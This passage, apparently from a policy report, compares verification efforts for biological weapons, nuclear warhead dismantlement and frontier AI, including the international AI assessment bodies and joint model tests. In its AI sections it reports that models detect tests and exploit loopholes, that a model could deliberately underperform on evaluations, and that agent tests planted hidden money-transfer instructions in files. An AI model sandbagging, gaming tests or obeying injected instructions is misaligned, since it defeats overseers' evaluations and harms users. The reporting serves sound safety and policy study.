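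VEREX also considered whether inspections would expose commercial secrets. The Netherlands and Canada had held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments found that inspectors had not compromised confidential information. The plants had cooperated, however, and VEREX agreed that the question needed more work.

The VEREX experts concluded by consensus that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention. They did not propose a verification system, which was outside their mandate. They also did not agree on a list of microbes, although they thought many of the measures required one. The Geneva experts of 1958 had recommended a complete system before governments discussed the risks, whereas VEREX left the design entirely to diplomats.

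### The protocol that failed in 2001

A special conference in September 1994 considered the report and set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate. The group's mandate called for measures that were reliable, cost-effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Those aims conflict, because limiting what a visit reveals to competitors may also limit what inspectors can learn.

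Tóth chaired these talks too, and in March 2001 he issued a compromise text of about 200 pages. Countries would have declared their most relevant facilities, including biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random, helped clear up doubts about declarations and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the text or any revision of it. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

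European governments and other supporters replied that the protocol did not have to detect every violation. If a country could no longer hide a weapons programme inside a large declared plant, it would have to build a secret plant, which would cost more and be more likely to be discovered. They added that the hosts of a visit could restrict access to sensitive equipment, as they already could under the chemical convention.

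The United States had good grounds to doubt that inspectors would catch a careful cheat. VEREX had found serious weaknesses in its measures, and the Nevada plant showed how small a production site could be. The protocol therefore could not have provided certainty, but governments might still have been safer with it than without it. The argument about business secrets was weaker, given the trial inspections, though these had not persuaded American drug companies. Critics suspected that Washington mainly wanted to protect its secret biodefence work, and the news of the Nevada plant six weeks later strengthened their case.

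In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other delegations were furious, the review conference adjourned for a year, and the group never met again.

### President Trump's AI verification system

BWC members did not formally discuss verification again for two decades, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics.

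On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone ...". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Kremlin's spokesman also welcomed the idea, according to Devdiscourse's *Russia Backs Global Ban on Biological Weapons*.

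The United States has provided few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, reports that the country submitted no working paper when the group met in December 2025. Instead it held a lunchtime event on 15 December, at which Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, listed possible uses of AI, including helping countries complete their voluntary reports, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might eventually support verification measures, but did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph.

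Software of this kind could be useful, but it would need data that governments do not yet have to supply. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that the convention's members have not agreed to.

The working group met again in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a day-by-day account by the observer Richard Guthrie, records American interventions on several subjects but none on an AI system. When delegates discussed future verification arrangements, the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding".

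### A science body for the biological treaty

The working group has come closer to agreement on a science and technology mechanism, which would give the BWC something like the OPCW's board. Experts would serve as individuals and could form temporary working groups. A review group would report to members every year and compile its findings for the review conference held every five years. Its immediate task would be to advise on new science, but a standing group could also work on questions that VEREX left open, such as which microbes to list.

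The international network of national science academies, the IAP, has already tried out such a body. In February 2024 it brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as one for two days, with AI as their topic (IAP, 2024). Like the seismologists' technical tests, the trial did not commit any government to anything.

The working group decides by consensus, so any member can hold up the whole package. Most delegations support the draft report, and Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two that have objected in recent sessions. Russia also blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting in December 2025. But in August 2026, the United States alone prevented agreement on the wording on geography and gender in the choice of experts. It also opposed letting donors outside the convention, such as the European Union, contribute to a fund for international cooperation.

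That fund belongs to a second mechanism, which would help countries obtain biological technology for peaceful use. Some members want to be able to challenge a refusal to export equipment, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counts these transfer controls among the most contested issues. Because many developing countries want the two mechanisms to advance together, this trade dispute could also cause the science mechanism to fail.

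By the end of the August session, delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft, at least informally. They are further from agreement than this suggests, because the remaining passages include some of the hardest, and no paragraph binds any country until all members accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

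Some delegates have privately wondered whether another forum would serve better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientists could then advise on investigations of suspected attacks, which the UN Secretary-General can already order. But governments disagree about those investigations too. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked the Secretary-General to organise a review of the rules, which date from 1989, according to Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

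## Expert groups on warhead dismantlement, with no treaty yet to serve

Specialists have worked out ways to check that a country has dismantled its nuclear warheads, but this work, like that on biological weapons, has not led to a verification system. Arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can count. When Princeton Alumni Weekly reported on a new inspection method, negotiators had not yet addressed how to verify the warheads themselves, partly because a check might expose classified information.

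If a treaty required a country to dismantle 100 warheads, it could hand over 100 dummies and keep the real ones, so inspectors would have to confirm that each object was genuine. They could measure the radiation it gives off, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's contents and layout. The country has military reasons to hide this information, and the NPT forbids it from helping countries without nuclear weapons build them.

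### A green light or a red one

An information barrier is equipment that shows only the yes-or-no answer to an agreed question about a secret object. The two sides first agree on attributes that a warhead should have. For example, it should contain plutonium, the plutonium should be weapons-grade, and its mass should exceed a minimum. They set this minimum well below the true mass so that a positive answer does not reveal the true mass.

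The host places the warhead, still in its closed container, in front of detectors connected to a shielded computer. Gamma rays show the isotopes present and their proportions, and neutrons help indicate the mass. The computer compares the readings with the agreed limits and turns on a green light if the object passes every test or a red light if it fails any. It then erases the readings.

Both sides have to trust this equipment. The host worries that it might store or transmit secret data, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to pass any object. One remedy is to build several identical sets and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. If a host rigged two sets out of ten, and the inspectors used one and took three others apart, they would be deceived about 13 per cent of the time. They could not take apart the set that had measured a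 real warhead, because it might still hold traces of the secret data.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and would be hard for both sides to check. Attributes can also be too easy to satisfy. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium might pass all three tests in the example, so a country with plutonium to spare could give some up and keep its warheads.

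### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Glaser and his colleagues proposed comparing each warhead with a trusted reference using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace such proofs to cryptography work in the 1980s.

Inspectors might take the reference warhead from a missile they choose at random at a military base, since a country that kept dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defences. The host would then send neutrons through the reference warhead and the item being tested. Dense material stops more neutrons, so detectors behind each object would record an image of its interior.

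To hide the image, the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand. They contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the host creates some bubbles in advance. In simulations that Glaser (2015) presented, the maximum count was 5,000. If R is the number of bubbles that neutrons passing through the reference would produce in a detector, the host loads it with

preload = 5,000 − R

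Suppose one detector is behind a dense part of the warhead and another is behind a light part, and a fake warhead is less dense in front of the first detector.

| Detector | R | Preload | Total for a genuine item | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the dense part | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Behind the light part | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A genuine item produces about 5,000 bubbles everywhere, so the inspectors see a blank image. The counts vary at random, with a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. The fake's count of 5,500 is seven standard deviations too high, which chance would almost never produce. The host must also vary the preload at random in the right way, or the scatter in the totals would reveal how many neutrons came through.

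A dishonest host could load the detectors to match a fake. The host therefore prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the test item. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, there is a 50 per cent chance that it ends up behind the reference and gives a visible mismatch. The chance of cheating successfully five times in a row is

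(1/2)^5 ≈ 3 per cent

Glaser puts the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

The three researchers published the method in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They tested it with calculations that modelled the removal of material from the test item. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later laboratory demonstration in which Sébastien Philippe and colleagues compared ordinary metal objects. The *Nature* paper suggested that the approach could also protect other confidential data, and researchers have since proposed private checks of AI workloads.

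The method has two weaknesses. A mismatch produces an image of the difference between the two objects, so an honest host that slightly misaligned a real warhead could reveal part of its design. And if the reference is a fake, every identical fake will pass, so governments would still have to agree on where the reference came from and how to guard it.

### Practising on stand-ins

From 1996 to 2002, the IAEA, Russia and the United States worked on the Trilateral Initiative. The IAEA was to confirm that plutonium from weapons the two countries no longer needed did not go back into warheads, even while its shape was still classified. The partners drafted a model legal agreement and developed attribute tests with an information barrier. American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian specialists at Los Alamos in 2000.

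In September 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA declared their work on the verification system complete. Neither government signed an agreement, so inspectors never used the system. Some technical questions remained, such as how the IAEA could be sure that nobody had tampered with equipment in a host country's plant. But the larger obstacle was that both governments had lost interest after new presidents took office.

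Britain and Norway then examined whether a country without nuclear weapons could help check dismantlement without learning how to build a bomb. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and the British playing the inspectors. The "weapon" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Inspectors used seals, cameras and a jointly built information barrier to follow it through dismantlement. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, dealt with access to a sensitive site.

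The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the US State Department and NTI launched in 2014, brought more than 25 countries into this work. The European Union takes part along with several of its members. The partnership divided dismantlement into 14 steps, from taking a warhead off its missile to disposing of the material. In 2019 France and Germany held an exercise at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, where inspectors tracked a mock warhead through the central steps. Russia and China sent observers to early meetings but did not stay.

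The British–Norwegian and partnership exercises tested seals, paperwork and access rules better than they tested the measurements, because the inspectors never had a real warhead to examine. The seismologists in Geneva had an easier task because they could test their network on earthquakes, which happen every day.

### Twenty-one experts

The United Nations has approached the subject through diplomacy, with two expert groups that did not test any equipment. The first, a group of governmental experts, delivered its report, the UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts to consider the role of verification* (2019), in May 2019. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly then asked for a second group of up to 25 people to build on that report and to consider, among other subjects, a possible standing body of scientists. That group adopted its report by consensus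 in May 2023.

The 2023 consensus was limited. The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* discusses the standing body, but Russia points out that the experts never agreed to create it. They also did not agree on whether it was useful to develop verification methods before a treaty existed.

VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, had promoted the idea since 2017. With Norwegian support, it consulted 63 delegates in Austria, South Africa, Japan and Brazil. VERTIC took the seismic group as its model, but its *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) warned that warheads would be a much broader subject. Experts would have to consider many kinds of material, equipment and facilities, some highly sensitive, without assuming which steps towards disarmament governments would take.

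Brazil and Norway brought the proposal to the General Assembly. Their *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* described a panel that would study methods but not negotiate a treaty. To save money, the panel would work only in English. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 164 to 1, with one abstention, to collect governments' views (UN General Assembly, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2024).

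In October 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the group by 167 votes to 2. The Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows Russia and the United States voting against, and Iran and Israel abstaining. North Korea does not appear in the record. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan) voted in favour, but the two that voted against own close to 90 per cent of the world's warheads. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives a final vote of 170 to 2.

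Supporters argue that countries will not give up their last weapons unless they can check that others are doing the same. The United Kingdom wrote that states would need "a high level of assurance" about one another's compliance. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025) also said that effective verification makes compliance more credible.

The opponents gave different reasons. Russia considers the basic concepts too undeveloped. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) endorsed better verification but objected to the group's "extensive costs". It also said that disarmament was not short of working groups and blamed Russia and China for failing to engage in arms control. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that the UN's cash shortage forced delegations to weigh the expense of every proposal.

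Governments also argued over what should happen if the experts disagree. Under the resolution, the experts are to seek consensus, but each may record a separate view if they cannot reach it. India, Russia and the United States voted against that paragraph, and China abstained. In 1958 the Soviet delegation would accept only a report that recommended a single design, so the weaknesses emerged only afterwards. Recording separate views would reveal such problems earlier, although a reluctant government could cite its own expert's dissent as a reason to do nothing.

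### The ban treaty's scientists

A different scientific body, the Scientific Advisory Group, already serves the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty has been in force since 2021 and had 74 parties in October 2025, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The group reports on nuclear arsenals, the risks and effects of nuclear war, and disarmament. It presented its first report, UNODA's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2023), to the treaty's parties that year and has since updated it.

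The ban treaty would allow a nuclear-armed country to join and then destroy its weapons, supervised by an international authority. The treaty's members had not chosen that authority by their March 2025 meeting. The scientists can advise them on what it would need, but the members have no warheads to test its methods on, and the countries that have warheads reject the treaty.

### Does preparation put off disarmament?

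Egypt voted for the new UN group but warned that governments might use talk about verification as a distraction or "an additional pretext to delay" disarmament, according to the UN transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt thought existing experience and the IAEA could already meet the need. Brazil and Norway agree that verification must never become an excuse for inaction.

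Experts have studied the subject for three decades, and no inspector has yet authenticated a warhead under a treaty. That fits Egypt's fear, but it does not show that the studies caused the delay. A government looking for a pretext to delay could have welcomed a group that will meet until 2029, yet the two countries with the most warheads to dismantle voted against it. They may have done so because an agreed method would make it harder to claim that nobody can verify a warhead.

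India raised a more practical objection, that verification rules usually come from a particular treaty and scientists can do only so much without one. Seismologists could design most of their network in advance because an underground explosion shakes the ground the same way whatever a treaty's terms. But a treaty that capped the number of stored warheads would require counting containers, while one that required dismantlement would involve tracking each object through a factory. Experts can prepare parts of either system, such as seals and information barriers, but they cannot decide how many warheads to check or how much plutonium an object must contain to pass until governments have agreed on what to give up.

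If treaty talks began, negotiators would already have tested procedures for tracking a warhead, two ways of authenticating it to choose from, and officials from many countries who have practised both sides of an inspection. Such people were valuable after the test-ban talks, when many of the Geneva seismologists helped to build the permanent network. But the seismologists could also draw on large national investments in stations and trials. The new UN resolution provides for meetings and a report but does not mention trials, so any further exercises will depend on volunteer countries.

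As of 2026, the group has been authorized but has not yet met. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February, leaving even less for the group to support than when Brazil and Norway proposed it. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to choose 21 experts from government nominees, to serve in a personal capacity. If none are American or Russian, the group will lack the people who have dismantled the most warheads. It is due to hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029, after which the Assembly will consider whether to extend its work.

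## The international panels that now assess AI

Experts on AI have already published international assessments, while the UN's experts on warhead dismantlement have not yet met. However, there is no AI treaty to verify. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit in 2023, and the United Nations appointed its own scientific panel on AI in February 2026. National institutes have also tested AI models together.

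Most of this work covers what AI can do and what harm it might cause. A short UN paper from June 2025 directly addresses how countries could check claims about one another's AI.

| Body | Subject | Members | Role of governments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | A writing team of over 30, with more than 100 experts contributing | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Two full reports so far, with updates in between |
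| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | Annual reports and thematic briefs |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Science questions for the UN, including AI verification | Independent scientists | No say over the board's assessment | Short briefs |
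| Network of national AI institutes | Common methods for testing AI models | Ten institutes or government offices | Set up or mandate the institutes | Joint tests |

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for this report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. The second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, and concentrates on the risks that arise with the most capable ones.

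More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The nominating bodies include China, the European Union and the UN but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities and institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, so the British government is more closely involved than most.

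Bengio and colleagues found that testing a model's safety before release had become harder. More models can now tell a test from real use, and more exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could release a model without discovering that it is dangerous. Evidence of actual harm is also patchy. Criminals use AI for fraud and blackmail, but there is little systematic data on how often they do so or how much damage they cause.

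The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations. Its chapters cover company practices, technical safeguards and models that anyone can download, but none is devoted to verifying an agreement between countries. A 2025 update counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks describe tests and precautions that the companies intend to apply, which gives outsiders something to check, but each company wrote its own.

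### Forty experts and two votes against

The UN panel began as a recommendation from an advisory body that the Secretary-General had asked to study international cooperation on AI (Minkara, 2026). The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates.

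In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Inquirer reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped run a large state-owned bank.

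The members serve until February 2029. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Governments appointed the members but do not approve what they write.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The report represents a broad consensus, but members do not have to endorse every point. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

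The panel's most important finding for verification is that AI is improving faster than scientists' ability to measure it. One reason is that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel concludes that confidence in a model's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

The tests themselves also wear out. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or it may have become too good for the test to measure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the best score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. Suppose that one model gets 95 per cent on a test of 200 questions and another gets 97 per cent. The first has missed ten questions and the second six. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the scores is

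√(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.97 × 0.03/200) ≈ 2 percentage points

The gap between the models is no larger than this, so it could easily be chance.

A harder problem is that tests may understate what a model can do. The panel warns that a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, either of its own accord or because a person told it to. A government could use this to evade a treaty that limits what models can do, much as it could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a cavity. The panel suggests more realistic tests, closer study of models' internal workings and monitoring after release, but outside evaluators often lack the access they need to study the inside of a company's private model.

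The panel observes that the leading companies set their own limits for when a model is too risky to release, "without standardized evaluation or external verification". It describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic". It also lists questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence, including how much AI helps people outside governments make biological weapons and whether existing rules on AI work. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, but the people who use them rarely measure their real-world effects.

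The panel and the Safety Report agree on much of this, but they are not independent sources. Bengio leads both, and at least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its points about testing.

### No military questions

Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to "the non-military domain", so the panel left out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. It also considers the misuse of chemistry and biology outside its mandate where military matters are involved. It may examine whether AI could help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it could help an army do so, although the model and much of the biology would be the same.

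Other bodies fill only part of this gap. The OPCW has had a working group on AI and chemical weapons, but members of the biological weapons treaty have not yet agreed to set up a scientific body.

The exclusion of military uses makes the panel much less useful for arms control than the Geneva seismologists, whose whole task was to monitor a military activity. Negotiators who wanted to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would need different experts. The exclusion would also matter for a treaty on training large models, because the same data centre can do civilian work one week and military work the next. The panel could advise on how to measure the centre's civilian use, but a government could prevent it from considering the rest by calling it military.

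The exclusion may have made it easier for military powers such as Russia and China to vote for the panel. It did not persuade the United States, which objected to the UN assessing AI at all.

### The UN brief on verification

The UN Scientific Advisory Board published *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief, on 13 June 2025, before the Assembly had created the panel. The brief gives the views of the board's scientists and does not commit the UN. The scientists consulted outside experts, including Benjamin Harack and Robert Trager, who have published their own study of AI verification.

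The board defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another party's actions. It separates what outsiders could check about AI from what they could not.

| Outsiders could check now or soon | Outsiders cannot yet check reliably |
|---|---|
| How much computing power a developer has, and how it divides it between training and running models | The inner workings of a model |
| Where the equipment is | Many properties of a model that its own developers have trouble establishing |
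| Where training data came from | |
| Whether a developer followed its safety procedures | |

Most of the items outsiders could check concern how people build and run a model, not what it can do. A treaty that limited the computing power used for training would therefore be easier to verify than one that banned models with a particular dangerous ability. But computing power measures danger only indirectly. Two models trained with the same amount of computing may differ in what they can do, just as two underground explosions of the same yield can produce different seismic magnitudes in different rock.

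The board considers computing power one of the most promising things to monitor, because advanced AI needs large amounts of it and the equipment is physical, countable and controlled by a few companies. It acknowledges that developers could evade some checks by renting data centres in other countries. It also reports that training compute for the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate it quadruples in a year, so an annual report may describe much smaller training runs than those under way when governments read it.

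The experts disagreed most about building verification into the hardware in a form that rival governments could rely on. Optimists thought this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it was impossible. The brief does not resolve the disagreement, and a negotiator could not base a treaty on either view, but the range of views shows where a trial would be most useful. Early estimates of how far a cavity could muffle a nuclear test also varied widely until experiments narrowed the range.

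### Three institutes, one model, different scores

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to test models themselves. In 2024 they formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied all ten member institutes and found three published joint tests.

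The first joint test took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes chose well-known public tests, even though these were probably too easy, because they wanted to learn how well they could work together on a test.

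Two of the tests allow a direct comparison. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a text, some of which the text does not answer, to find out whether the model makes something up. Testers score SQuAD answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answer that is right) and recall (the share of the right answer that the model gave):

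F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model answers with five words, and three of them appear in the correct four-word answer, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is about 0.67.

| Institute | GSM8K, per cent correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after correction | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
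| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The mathematics scores differed by more than six points at first. The institutes exchanged their code and the model's full answers, and traced the gap to two choices, the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way the scoring program extracted the answer from the text. The limit matters because a model that reaches it may never give an answer. After Singapore's correction the three scores were close, although the British and American margins of error still did not overlap.

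The SQuAD scores differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. All three results were valid, but the American score is closer to what the model can do with help, and the others are closer to what it does for an ordinary user.

For a treaty, this difference could decide whether a country was found to have broken the rules. If governments restricted any model scoring above 80 on some test, and the three institutes got these results, the American institute would report a violation and the British and Singaporean institutes would not. Governments would have to agree beforehand on how hard a tester should try to bring out a model's abilities. A tester who tries harder will miss fewer dangerous models, but governments may then disagree about whether anyone would use a model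 the way the tester did.

### Nine languages and a fake set of tools

The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) includes detailed studies of nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu.

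The third, in 2025, dealt with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one part of it tested two models for fraud and for leaking private information, in English and eight other languages. The 158 tasks included direct requests to commit fraud and harmless requests with a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools only simulated these actions.

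People judged the results, and so did two other AI models. The institutes then calculated how often the human and the AI judge disagreed:

discrepancy rate = disagreements / tasks that the human could judge

Using AI judges would make large tests much cheaper, but this rate does not show whether a judge misses harmful behaviour or reports harm where there was none. Anyone using such judges to verify a treaty would need to know how often each error occurs.

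The agents passed only about 40 per cent of the tasks in English, according to a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, compared with up to 99 per cent in the earlier exercise, which had used conversations. The institute cautions that the two exercises used different models and data. An agent could also fail a task without doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. A more capable model might therefore score better without being safer.

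### How close these were to a technical test

In the joint exercises, as in the seismologists' early trials, several countries applied the same procedure before any treaty required it, found that their results disagreed and worked out why. The AI institutes corrected the mathematics scores within weeks, whereas the seismologists' data centres still disagreed seven years after their first full test.

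But the institutes have only practised examining a model that they already had. They have not tried to find a hidden model or check whether a government had understated the size of a training run. The institutes also chose the models and tasks themselves, whereas the seismologists could practise on earthquakes, which no participant had arranged. The institutes did not estimate a detection threshold.

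Participation was also narrower than in the seismologists' first full test, which included both the United States and the Soviet Union. The AI network has no Chinese member, and the United States helped lead its first exercise but is not named as a participant in the other two.

Some members also depend on others to run the tests. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and translated and checked material in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tests, and France and South Korea tried their own variations. Britain led separate tests of hacking ability, which the EU's AI Office helped to run, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues argue that an institute needs computing power, access to models and the freedom to publish to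 evaluate AI independently, and that contributing to a test is not enough. A country accused of breaking an AI treaty would want to repeat the test itself, as national data centres can do with seismic recordings.

Access can also depend on another government. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing until October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

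### Should governments have a say in the findings?

Governments have little control over what either the Safety Report or the UN panel writes, and specialists disagree about whether that is a strength. Pouget and Dennis, who have studied how to design such assessments, want governments involved so that the findings carry weight. The IPCC's findings gain that weight because governments approve them line by line. The United States, by contrast, voted against the UN panel, so it can dismiss the panel's findings without contradicting itself.

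Others put independence first. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and a group of other countries, called scientific excellence and independence essential to its legitimacy. Britain took a similar view and asked the members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Independence also saves time, and a dispute like the one over the IPCC's publication schedule would do even more damage in a field that changes as fast as AI.

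Which side is right depends partly on how governments want to use the findings. A warning that safety tests are becoming unreliable is most useful if it comes quickly and no government can soften it. But a treaty's definition of a forbidden training run has no force until the parties accept it. An AI agreement could divide the work as the climate treaties do for national inventories, letting experts publish warnings freely while governments decide only on the definitions that bind them.

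Neither AI body has a mandate to write such definitions, so government involvement would not by itself produce rules an inspector could use. It would, however, give the bodies' findings about risk more authority.

### What counts as an incident?

The United States and China have the most computing power for AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Trump did not want to share much, saying "I'm not looking to open it up," because he believed that the United States was at least a year ahead.

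The White House gave no starting date for the channel. The Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that the announcement also left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information the two sides would share. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash.

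Scientists could help with a definition. The same article describes researcher Christopher LaRoche's scenario in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without anyone ordering an attack. Neither government has an obvious way to assure the other that it was an accident. Investigators would have to use incomplete records to distinguish a runaway agent from a deliberate attack, much as seismologists distinguish earthquakes from explosions. The two countries could agree in advance on which records to keep and exchange, but the known terms of the channel do not require this.

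Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

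VOA found that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Without such limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves a target after two seconds is involved in the decision, but has probably given it less thought than most people would hope. Nobody could verify a commitment as vague as the one Bessent described, and the UN panel cannot help make it more precise because the subject is military.

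Before the meeting, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest step, but it could bring China into work the network of institutes has so far done without it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

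### Four hundred scientists ask for a new body

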